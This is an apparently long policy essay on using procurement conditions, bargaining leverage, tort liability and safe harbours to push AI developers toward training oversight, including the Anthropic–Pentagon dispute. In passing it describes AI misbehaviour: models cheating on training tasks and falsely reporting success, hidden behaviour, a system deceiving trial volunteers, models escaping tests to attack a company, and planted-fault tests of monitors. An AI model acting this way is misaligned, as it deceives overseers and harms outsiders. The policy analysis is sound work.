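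The planted faults test the reviewers as well as the software, so they could expose staff who dismiss correct warnings. If the developer catches all of 50 planted faults, the assessor can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 94% of faults like them. The result is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant. Inspecting on the developer's premises avoids most of the trade secrets problem, but only if the developer trusts the assessor, and few people are qualified for the job.

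The condition also has gaps that better drafting would only partly close:

- **Models that already exist.** An agency usually buys a model that the developer has finished training. If the condition covers past runs, developers without records cannot bid. If it covers only future runs, the agency spends the first months using a model that may have had little oversight.
- **A special government version.** The developer could supervise one model for the government closely and train its commercial models as before. The public would still bear most of the original risk. Extending the condition to all of a developer's frontier training would solve this, but procurement law can stand in the way. EU rules, for example, require conditions to relate to what the government is buying, which excludes demands about a company's general policies.
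- **Sales through another company.** Under GSA's final text, terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a cloud provider hosts the model and keeps the data to itself, the developer may fall outside the clause. A training condition would have to follow the model instead.

The last change would meet resistance. Nvidia told GSA in the summer that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reported, and GSA moved in that direction. Nvidia's position makes sense for protecting government data, but obligations for training oversight should fall on the developer, because it controls the training even if it never sees a government document.

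### Small bidders and lost suppliers

Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. Over three years, a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor costs about 3.5% of revenue for a defence contractor with $1 million in yearly sales, but only about 0.04% for a company with $100 million. The training condition would be far worse for a small AI company if it applied directly, because a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has no training records and no power to demand them.

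Trade groups raised versions of this problem with GSA. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) warned that needlessly burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the June draft's flowdown terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These groups have an interest in lighter terms. GSA's concessions may have answered some of their complaints, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw obstacles in the final text.

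Losing suppliers also costs the government money. If three developers would have bid for a $350 million contract and only one meets the condition, that developer can charge more. A 20% increase would cost the government $70 million, as much as paying the shortfall directly. The agency would also have fewer alternatives if the model turned out badly.

A government could limit the damage by applying the condition only to developers of frontier models and giving each model one certificate that every reseller can use. A small company would then only have to choose a certified model. Many agencies could also combine their buying power by requiring the same certificate. One $50 million contract is far too small to change the decision in the worked example, but ten would bring in $100 million in profit. This works only if all ten agencies are willing to refuse an uncertified model, even one that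 is cheaper or more capable than the certified ones.

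## Bargaining power in US federal AI contracts since 2025

A government can require evidence of oversight in a contract only if the developer agrees. Whether the developer agrees depends on each side's outside option, meaning what that side would do without the deal. An agency with several good models to choose from can easily turn down a deal, and so can a developer with many other customers. US agencies began buying frontier models on a large scale in 2025, and one of those purchases led to a public dispute over the developer's safeguards.

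### How outside options shape a contract

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two bargainers would divide the gains from a deal, given a few assumptions about what a reasonable agreement looks like. If they can settle up in money, each gets its outside option plus half of the extra value that the deal creates. Suppose a deal is worth *G* in total, and the seller and the buyer would get *s* and *b* without it. The seller then gets

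*s* + ½(*G* − *s* − *b*).

Suppose an agency values a model at $500 million and the developer would spend $280 million supplying it, so *G* is $220 million. If neither side has an alternative, the developer makes half of that, $110 million, and the price is $390 million. If a rival offers a model that would leave the agency $80 million better off than it would be with no model, the developer's profit falls to $70 million and the price to $350 million. The agency saves $40 million even though it doesn't buy from the rival.

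Outside options affect the price but not whether the contract requires oversight. Suppose oversight would cost this developer a net $70 million (the shortfall in the worked example) and the agency values it at $100 million. Including it makes the deal worth $30 million more, so both sides gain and the price rises to $435 million. If the agency values oversight at only $40 million, the two sides do better without it, however strong the agency's position.

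An agency may well value oversight at less than it costs. Here, oversight would cost $70 million and prevent the $320 million of uncompensated harm to outsiders. If the agency gained nothing itself, it would pay for oversight only if it valued preventing each dollar of that harm at 22 cents or more.

### The 2025 deals

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for work across the department. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, and the total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025).

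These sums were modest for the sellers and soon became trivial. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so its whole two-year award was worth at most 1.2% of one quarter's sales. A year earlier, when the award was new, it would have been 14%. Anthropic's outside option had become much better while the award's ceiling stayed the same.

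Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI chatbots under deals announced in 2025. OpenAI offered the executive branch a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). Less than a week later, GSA (2025) announced a $1 deal for Claude that also covered Congress and the courts. In September, xAI charged 42 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). The government had previously paid $191 per user for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

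A seller can gain a lot from a deal like this, because staff get used to the product, agencies build their work around it, and the seller can charge more later. GSA has since announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, expected to begin in October 2026, under which agencies pay for what they use at a 50% discount. If a free year for a million users cost a developer $40 million, and those users then brought in $20 million of profit a year, the developer would earn $45 million over 27 months and recover its costs. The agencies' outside option would also get worse, because switching would require their staff to learn a different product.

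An agency has little power to enforce the terms of a contract that pays the seller almost nothing. Withholding 20% of a one-dollar payment costs the seller 20 cents, and a seller that loses money on the contract might not mind if it is canceled. The agency has to rely on the seller's interest in future sales, which it may not have promised.

The government did obtain some assurance about Anthropic and Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Claude also received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified government work. Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers test it on realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines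 and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

None of these checks covers how closely Anthropic supervised the training. CDAO's announcement contains no condition on such supervision for any of the four developers, although the full contracts may include unannounced terms.

### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

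In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The two sides kept exchanging drafts by email while arguing in public.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Alternatively,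 the Pentagon might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of March 4, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The formal designation letter reached the company later that day.

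Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws with different routes for appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the other designation in force while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

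The final rulings favored opposite sides. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **The law** | Covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
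| **Risk from Claude** | Not shown, since Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it | Well supported, since trained-in restrictions had blocked government tasks |
| **The Pentagon's motive** | To punish public criticism | To exclude a company that refused an essential contract term |
| **Procedure** | Unfair, with no chance to respond beforehand | Fair, with prompt notice and a chance to contest |

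The difference between the laws explains part of the conflict, because "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Washington ruling stands in the meantime.

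### The case for each side

The government's case starts with who should decide how the military uses its tools. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and elected officials are accountable for the rest. Hegseth objected to a private company holding an effective veto over military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them for real-time permission if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call.

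The government also argued that it could not tell how Claude would behave. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into the model, and the D.C. Circuit's majority noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing government tasks. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas. The majority concluded that this left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model would work as needed.

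Government lawyers also worried that Anthropic might later build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its policies, according to Lawfare. If a new version of Claude performed worse on tasks that the company disapproved of, ordinary tests might not detect this. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

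Anthropic defended its two limits mostly on practical grounds. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon had accepted both limits for two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Anthropic also disputed that it could interfere with military operations. It cannot alter, shut down or observe a model that the Pentagon is running. The refusals that the government cited in the California case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for national security work. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how it used Claude in the overseas operation.

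The government's conduct makes the fear of sabotage hard to believe. It kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating the company a risk, and by April it was discussing collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented from the Washington ruling, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

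The worry about unpredictable models is more serious, but it is not specific to Anthropic. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and said that a loss of trust set Anthropic apart. It also argued that the company could have secretly changed a model whatever the contract said, so signing the contract would not have removed the worry.

### What exclusion costs a seller

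Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to end the relationship by letting the contract lapse, which would have cost Anthropic at most $40 million in profit at the 20% margin assumed earlier. Anthropic told the California court that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $2 billion, the lowest reading, Anthropic would lose $400 million in profit at the same margin, ten times the most it could have earned from the contract.

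Most of that loss would come from other customers. More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they had doubts about doing business with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only in its accounts department might drop it to avoid having to prove where it uses the model.

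The feared losses did not show up in Anthropic's total sales, which were about twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But Judge Lin's order had blocked the broadest measures since March, so those sales do not measure what the full ban would have cost Anthropic.

Nash showed in 1953 that threats like this change the terms of a deal by lowering the other side's outside option. Suppose the agency in the earlier example, which could still buy from the rival, can also cost the developer $1 billion in other business if the talks fail. With *s* at minus $1 billion, the developer would sign a contract that left it $430 million worse off than if the agency had never approached it. This assumes that the developer believes the threat and that carrying it out costs the agency nothing.

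A government that wanted oversight could use a threat of this size very effectively. With $400 million of profit at stake, even an 18% chance of exclusion would mean an expected loss of $72 million, more than the $70 million shortfall. A tender far below the break-even size could therefore change a developer's decision if failing to qualify also cost it business elsewhere.

The same threat would work just as well for a harmful demand. A developer would drop a precaution to avoid losing $400 million, even if the precaution were worth far more than that to the public. Ordinary contract conditions are a weaker incentive, but they also give the buyer less power to impose harmful demands. They are also more likely to survive a legal challenge, since a judge has already found the broadest version of this threat illegal.

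The threat may also discourage companies from selling to the government at all. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the government would treat them similarly without any findings or process. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors uncertain about which conduct could get them excluded. A company facing that risk would want a higher price for a federal contract or might not bid, and the government would have fewer suppliers.

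### Rival suppliers and weaker safeguards

As Hegseth's remark about other vendors made plain, the Pentagon had an outside option. It had signed up four frontier developers in 2025, and OpenAI announced a new agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked soon afterwards, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safety measures as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but OpenAI was already supplying the replacement.

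The Pentagon still could not switch suppliers immediately. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, and the threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act makes sense only if Claude was hard to replace. Even though models may score about the same on a benchmark, an agency has to test a new one, connect it to secure systems and retrain its staff. To keep its bargaining power, a buyer needs at least two suppliers in working use, which costs more than approving a second supplier without using it.

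Competition among developers helps a buyer get what it wants, and in these contracts the government wanted fewer restrictions. If one developer insists on a limit and its rivals do not, it loses the sale, even if they all privately think the limit is sensible. The same pressure makes developers underspend on oversight, but here it comes from the customer.

The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to supervise training less. Anthropic could have accepted every lawful use and kept all its monitors, because limits on use concern what a customer may do with a model, while oversight concerns how the model learns to behave. But the September ruling makes use limits harder to separate from oversight, because the majority counted restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as part of the risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a developer that wants federal business now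 has a reason to train fewer refusals or to sell the government a separate model with fewer.

A separate model for government is not necessarily less safe. Government users have legitimate reasons to ask about subjects, such as disease outbreaks and cyberattacks, that a public chatbot might refuse to discuss, and Anthropic has already made a special version for them. But whoever oversees that version's training has to check that removing some refusals has not weakened others.

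### Could security agencies demand oversight?

The Pentagon arguably should want more oversight than other customers. A model that has learned to cheat on its training tasks might report that it had secured a network when it had only found a way to pass the check. In war, such a false report could get people killed. Suppose the Pentagon thought oversight would lower the chance of a $10 billion military failure by one percentage point. Oversight would be worth $100 million to the Pentagon alone, as in the earlier example, and the Pentagon would gain by paying the developer to do it.

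The government's own argument in court supports the same conclusion. If models are black boxes that could contain hidden behaviour, testing the finished product will not show whether they do, and excluding one supplier leaves the same problem with the others. Training records and tests with planted faults, as in the invented contract condition, would reduce the doubt but not remove it.

Security agencies are also better placed than most buyers to ask for such evidence, because they have cleared staff who can inspect trade secrets. Hegseth's January memorandum shows that the Pentagon can quickly put a new term into all its AI contracts. The Pentagon used that memorandum to demand freedom of use, but it could use a similar one to require evidence of oversight.

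The main weakness in this argument is that a military buyer means something narrower by reliability than the public means by safety. Both want a model that does not cheat or break out of its test environment, but they may disagree about a model that faithfully carries out an order to monitor millions of people. Evidence of oversight would show the buyer whether training had produced the behaviour the developer intended, but people could still disagree about what that behaviour should be.

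A requirement this strict could leave the buyer with fewer suppliers at first, but announcing it well in advance would give more developers time to qualify.

A developer would have its own reason to hesitate before handing over thorough training records. Unless the contract limited how the government could use them, the government might use them as evidence for excluding the developer. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude, including the principles it tries to instil, and training records would contain far more of this kind of material.

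## Liability as a price on poor oversight

Liability can reach any developer, including those a contract condition misses because they don't want the contract. People harmed by a model can sue for damages even if they never dealt with the company. The prospect of damages works like a price, which a developer can lower by reducing the risk. In theory, several liability rules lead companies to take the right amount of care, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The theory assumes perfect information, courts that work properly and companies that face the full legal consequences of their actions.

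### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. The developer in the worked example has faced this rule so far. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*.

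Economists usually apply the Hand formula to the harm that a precaution would prevent. In the worked example, *L* already stands for the most the developer can pay, so write *H* for the whole harm. Skipping oversight is then negligent if

*C* < (*p₀* − *p₁*)*H*.

Oversight costs $150 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm, so a court that knew these figures would find a developer negligent for skipping it.

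### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Such a company has too little reason to be careful because it can lose only part of what it might owe, but how much this matters depends on the liability rule.

| Expected amounts, in $ million | Strict liability | Negligence |
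|---|---|---|
| Damages without oversight | 200 | 200 |
| Damages with oversight | 120 | 0 |
| Saving from oversight | 80 | 200 |
| Cost of oversight | 150 | 150 |
| **Gain from adopting oversight** | **−70** | **50** |

Strict liability leaves the $70 million shortfall because a careful developer still pays for the disasters that oversight fails to prevent. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing for those disasters, so oversight saves it the whole $200 million and is worth buying.

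In this example, strict liability works only if the developer can pay at least $37.5 billion, because 0.4% of that sum is $150 million. Negligence works if the developer can pay at least $15 billion, because 1.0% of that sum is $150 million. The developer can pay $20 billion, which is enough for negligence to work but not strict liability.

Like a subsidy, however, a negligence rule does nothing to discourage models whose remaining risk outweighs their value. The newcomer whose model was worth $500 million would spend $150 million on oversight and keep $350 million, while outsiders would bear $600 million of expected harm.

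Frontier developers are worth far more than $20 billion on paper, and their shareholders would lose much of that value if a disaster ruined the company. This gives them a reason to be careful that the example leaves out. But that incentive depends on people tracing the disaster to the company, and most of the value is expected future profit, which victims cannot collect once it is gone. Insurance may not fill the gap. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's filing warns a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is 1.5% of the harm in the worked example.

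A developer may also expect the government to rescue it, which Trout calls "charity hazard". If the developer in the example thought there was a 50% chance that taxpayers would pay its damages, oversight would save it only $100 million under a negligence rule, so it would skip the oversight. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government will not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). That promise would be hard to keep if hospitals and banks depended on the developer's models.

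### Proving a lapse in training

The advantage of negligence depends on courts catching careless developers. Let *q* be the chance that a court holds a careless developer liable after a disaster. The developer adopts oversight if

*q* *p₀L* ≥ *C*,

which here means that *q* must be at least 75%. Mistakes in the other direction raise the bar. If courts wrongly blamed a careful developer after one disaster in ten, oversight would no longer reduce its expected damages to zero but to $12 million, and *q* would have to be at least 81%.

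Reaching 75% would be difficult because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and victims may not know that a model was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that someone hit by malware may never learn that the attacker wrote it with an AI tool. A victim who does identify the model has to find a fault somewhere in months of training, perhaps in one of thousands of environments. Courts can order a company to hand over internal records, but few judges or jurors could interpret them without experts, and many qualified experts work for developers.

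The standard of care is also unsettled. The Hand formula requires an estimate of how far oversight lowers the chance of disaster, which nobody can yet measure. If a court put the reduction at 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.4, it would value oversight at $100 million and excuse the developer for not spending $150 million on it. Courts often look at what other companies do, but competitors may all do too little. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care, but a judge would need some confidence to say the same about AI training.

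Even after proving a lapse, the victim has to show that it caused the harm. This is a serious problem in the worked example, because most of the disasters would happen anyway. Oversight would have prevented only 40% of a careless developer's disasters. The incentive depends on how a court deals with that fact:

- If the court can tell which disasters oversight would have prevented, it holds the developer liable in 40% of cases. Expected damages are $80 million, and the developer skips oversight, just as it does under strict liability.
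- If the court has only the statistics and asks whether the lapse was more likely than not to blame, the answer is always no. The developer never pays.
- If the court awards 40% of the harm after every disaster, the developer owes $40 billion each time. It can pay only $20 billion, so its expected damages are $200 million and it buys oversight.

Some US states already award damages in proportion to the chance of survival a patient loses through a doctor's mistake. Extending that approach to AI would do more to encourage oversight than a stricter definition of reasonable care. Without proportional damages, negligence has no advantage over strict liability in this example, even if courts are perfectly accurate.

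Good records could settle causation in a particular case. If a monitor raised an alarm and a reviewer dismissed it, as happened at Anthropic, a victim could point to the mistake. But a developer that never installed the monitor has no such record. The threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage companies from keeping records, which would harm oversight. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers investigating cyberattacks sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because opponents could use the information in court.

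### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to hold developers financially responsible for disasters whose damages they could not pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts or legislatures should treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. American law imposes strict liability for such activities, so victims would not have to prove negligence. But strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

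Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, in smaller cases. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some become ill. The developer can afford to compensate them. But the incident shows that the system would deceive people to reach a goal, and a more powerful system with the same flaw might do harm that no company could pay for. Weil calls this an uninsurable risk and would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to reflect it. Weil would also drop the usual requirement that courts find malice or recklessness before awarding such damages. The proposal also includes compulsory insurance.

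Suppose that the careless developer in the worked example has a 10% chance of a smaller incident, in which its model breaks into another company and does $50 million of damage, and that oversight reduces this chance to 6%. The tax on risk would be $800 million without oversight and $480 million with it. An award of $8 billion for each smaller incident, which the developer could pay, unlike a $100 billion judgment, would make its expected punitive damages equal to this tax, since 10% of $8 billion is $800 million and 6% is $480 million. Oversight would then save the developer $320 million in expected punitive damages as well as the original $80 million, so the developer would buy it.

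### Objections to Weil's proposal

The proposal depends on smaller incidents that reveal the larger danger, and many lawsuits don't involve such incidents. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for $110 million over a false claim in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The alleged damage is large, but a false summary is weak evidence that a model might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's July 2026 break-ins would be better candidates for the proposal. Even then, a developer might find a cheap way to prevent the visible incidents without making a disaster any less likely. Weil would give larger awards in cases where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, but a court would need considerable technical help to identify them.

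A highly capable model might also behave well until it could do enormous harm. If no smaller incident was likely before then, punitive damages would provide no deterrent.

The award is also hard to set because its size depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk when they decide how strict a rule should be. The estimate also doesn't have to be very accurate to change the developer's decision in the example, where an award of about $1.7 billion, roughly a fifth of the ideal figure, would be enough. An award that was far too high would be more damaging because it could keep useful models off the market.

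The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. An $8 billion award for $50 million of damage is a ratio of 160 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be lawful. At nine to one, the award would be $450 million, and oversight would save the developer about $100 million in total, which is not enough. An earlier Supreme Court decision let judges also consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused. It is uncertain whether judges would extend that to a disaster with a 1% chance of happening.

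A lawsuit can also take years, while developers replace their best models every few months. Weil responds that liability changes behaviour as soon as companies expect it, before any verdict. That is true of an established rule, but developers have less reason to fear a theory that no court has accepted. Legislation could settle the theory's legal status sooner. Even then, like any charge imposed after harm occurs, liability would do little to deter a developer that underestimates the risk.

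Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that greater liability would improve safety much. They expect insurers to end up deciding which safeguards developers need, without good data on which ones work. They think the likely result would be symbolic safeguards and better legal defences. This objection is stronger for rare disasters than for common accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, where insurers can learn from experience.

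### The law in late 2026

American states have mostly required AI developers to disclose information instead of making them liable for more harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It limits penalties to $1 million per violation, even if the violation contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This maximum penalty is one seventieth of the shortfall in the worked example. The cap doesn't limit the damages that victims might win under ordinary tort law.

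New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue for harm done by a model.

California had come close to adopting a tougher law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the attorney general sue those that did not. Schwarcz and Wolff think the state was wise to concentrate on reporting in 2025, because regulators and insurers need the data. Disclosure could also help in court. A judge can see from a published safety plan what the developer considered reasonable, and a developer would have trouble defending a failure to follow its own plan.

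The European Union has gone further, but only for some kinds of harm. Its new product liability directive applies to products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of data can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules address much of the difficulty of proving a lapse in training and give developers a reason to keep good records. However, companies cannot claim under the directive, so a business in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis.

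A separate AI liability directive would have made it easier to sue over negligence. The European Commission dropped it in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, as Riedenstein reports.

The US government has praised liability but done little to define it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI's creators liable (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but legal experts doubt that current US law covers AI agents that act against instructions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). One difficulty is that American courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger money but injures nobody and damages no property, so a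 company that spends millions cleaning up after a rogue agent might recover nothing.

The administration made an exception to its position in November, when its AI task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This would encourage reporting but would not necessarily affect private lawsuits.

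The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

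### Lawsuits against developers

The best-known injury cases concern chatbots and suicide. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, an early sign that courts might treat a chatbot app as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

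The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before a competitor, and that the company's systems flagged hundreds of the boy's messages about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If a court accepted hurried testing as evidence of negligence, other developers would have a concrete reason to spend longer on testing.

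These cases are easier to bring than a catastrophe case would be. The families had records of the conversations, knew which company to sue and could describe a particular warning the company had missed. The sums are also small enough for a developer to pay.

### What developers want

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked the state to rely less on enforcement before any harm occurred and more on liability afterwards. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

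Anthropic now wants both regulation and liability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. On November 30, 2026, he set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including outside audits and limits on the pace of development. In the passage on liability, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that new regulation should not weaken existing tort law, that complying with the regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.

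The essay also says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic's earlier draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not consider it clearly better than passing no bill.

Amodei supports a form of negligence liability, in which companies would pay for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". This is less demanding than Weil's proposal, and victims would still have to prove a lapse. Amodei would also divide responsibility according to fault, so if a criminal used a model to attack a power grid, the developer would owe only its own share of the damage. In the worked example, that share would have to be at least 15%, or $15 billion, for oversight to be worth paying for, even if courts held every careless developer liable.

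## Legal protection for developers who prove good oversight

Amodei wants developers to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with regulation. A safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they show they took care. It costs the government little because the cost falls on victims, who lose some or all of their right to damages.

### How a safe harbour works

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbour for developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which later proposals call independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each IVO would write its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer would pick an IVO, show that it met the standards and accept annual audits.

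In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of private claims for harm) over what other people did with its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer. The hospital could still sue if a model escaped from the developer's own tests and attacked it, much as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

A developer could lose this protection in three ways. The safe harbour would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The IVO could withdraw the developer's certificate if the developer broke the standards. The commission could also revoke the licence of a negligent IVO, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified.

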